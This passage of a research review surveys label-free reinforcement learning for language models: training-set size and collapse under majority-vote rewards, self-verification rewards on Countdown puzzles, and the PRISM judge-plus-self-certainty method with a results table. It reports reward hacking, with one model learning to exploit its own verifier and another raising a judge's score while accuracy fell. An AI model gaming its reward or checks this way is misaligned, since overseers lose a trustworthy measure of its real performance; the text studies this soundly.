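If collapse comes from sharpening a model's answers to thousands of problems, training on fewer might avoid it. He et al. tested this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and a reward for matching the majority answer. They drew training sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k and trained on each for 600 updates of 32 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the sets of 32 never collapsed and the sets of 512 always did.

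They suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 updates, the model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of 0.057 from the original, and the model trained on 512 had about twice that.

Repetition is a simpler mechanism that may contribute. With 32 problems, the model sees each one 600 times, and its attempts soon agree. Once every attempt at a problem gives the same answer, the training signals are zero and the model learns almost nothing more from it. With 16,384 problems, the model sees most of them only once or twice, so it keeps getting problems on which its attempts disagree.

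Small problem sets suit test-time training, in which a model trains on the problems it must solve. When the researchers trained on the 40 problems from AMC 2023, a mathematics contest, accuracy on those problems rose and then held steady, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong still improved AIME scores.

That last result makes it hard to attribute the gains to confidence that tracks correctness. On the training problems, agreement approaches 100% whether the answer is right or wrong, so it becomes useless as a sign of correctness. The experiments show that a small training set limits the damage, at least for one small model and one reward, but they don't show where between 128 and 512 problems the danger begins.

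### Adding a check on the reasoning

He and colleagues also tried having the model verify its own answers on Countdown, the same kind of arithmetic puzzle that Gai and colleagues used. Making 936 from 467, 55 and 524 takes some searching, but checking that 467 + 524 − 55 = 936 takes two calculations. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base each wrote solutions to 4,000 training puzzles, then answered a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct. That answer was the reward.

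Training with self-verification gave both models higher accuracy on 1,000 separate puzzles than rewarding high average log-probability did. Around update 200, the model's verdicts on its own answers became less accurate as it learned to exploit its own checking. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the model's true success rate kept rising.

Accuracy above 50% is a low bar, since a verifier that approves everything is right half the time when half the solutions are correct. But training doesn't need a very accurate verifier, because right solutions get more reward on average as long as the model approves them more often than wrong ones.

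He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward, although the same model solves the problem and checks the answer. The method resembles P(True), in which a model also judges its own answer. Unlike a reward for fluent text, it requires the model to perform a new calculation, which helps most when checking is much easier than solving. Checking a proof or a long argument may be nearly as hard as producing one. The models' ability to follow the verification prompt also mattered, and instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to its wording than base models.

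Ghimire and colleagues use a separate judge in their method, PRISM. The judge, GenPRM-7B, is a process reward model, which means that it grades the steps of a solution as well as the result. It reasons about the solution, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on each paragraph and one on the whole. If m is the lowest probability of "yes" for any paragraph and r is the probability for the whole, the score is

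2mr / (m + r)

With m = 0.2 and r = 0.9, the score is 0.33, so one doubtful step lowers it sharply. PRISM turns the judge's score and self-certainty into separate training signals, each relative to the group of attempts. It then multiplies the self-certainty signal by a weight and adds the two signals together.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved after training.

| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva |
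|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | untrained | 68.6 | 57.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | answer key | 84.6 | 67.2 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | judge only | 74.6 | 62.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | judge and self-certainty | 82.3 | 63.6 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | untrained | 57.1 | 61.4 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | answer key | 67.9 | 72.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | judge only | 51.4 | 58.0 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | judge and self-certainty | 84.3 | 73.2 | 37.9 |

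When the 3B model was trained with the judge alone, the judge's score kept rising while measured accuracy dropped, because the model had stopped putting its answers in the required box. Rewarding self-certainty quickly taught the model to box its answers. Self-certainty may therefore contribute to PRISM largely by fixing the formatting, as in the early gains from self-certainty alone.

The paper reports an average gain of 34 points over self-certainty training, but about four fifths of this comes from the 3B model, whose self-certainty run had already collapsed. Stopping self-certainty training early gives a fairer comparison. With PRISM, the 3B model gained 13.7 points on GSM8K and 5.8 on MATH-500, close to what Zhao and colleagues' 3B model gained from self-certainty alone. PRISM's main advantage is that a developer doesn't have to know when to stop training.

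After PRISM training, the 3B model's self-certainty also separated right from wrong MATH-500 answers better than after training on self-certainty alone. But this comparison pools different problems, and one of the two models had collapsed, so it is stronger evidence that PRISM avoids some of the damage than that it improves on the original model.

PRISM doesn't need answers to its training problems, but it depends on an already trained judge and can reinforce any mistake the judge misses. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* proposes using a model from a different family as the verifier, without training it further for the task. The argument is that a model can exploit another family's biases less easily than its own. Errors that both families share would still pass the check.
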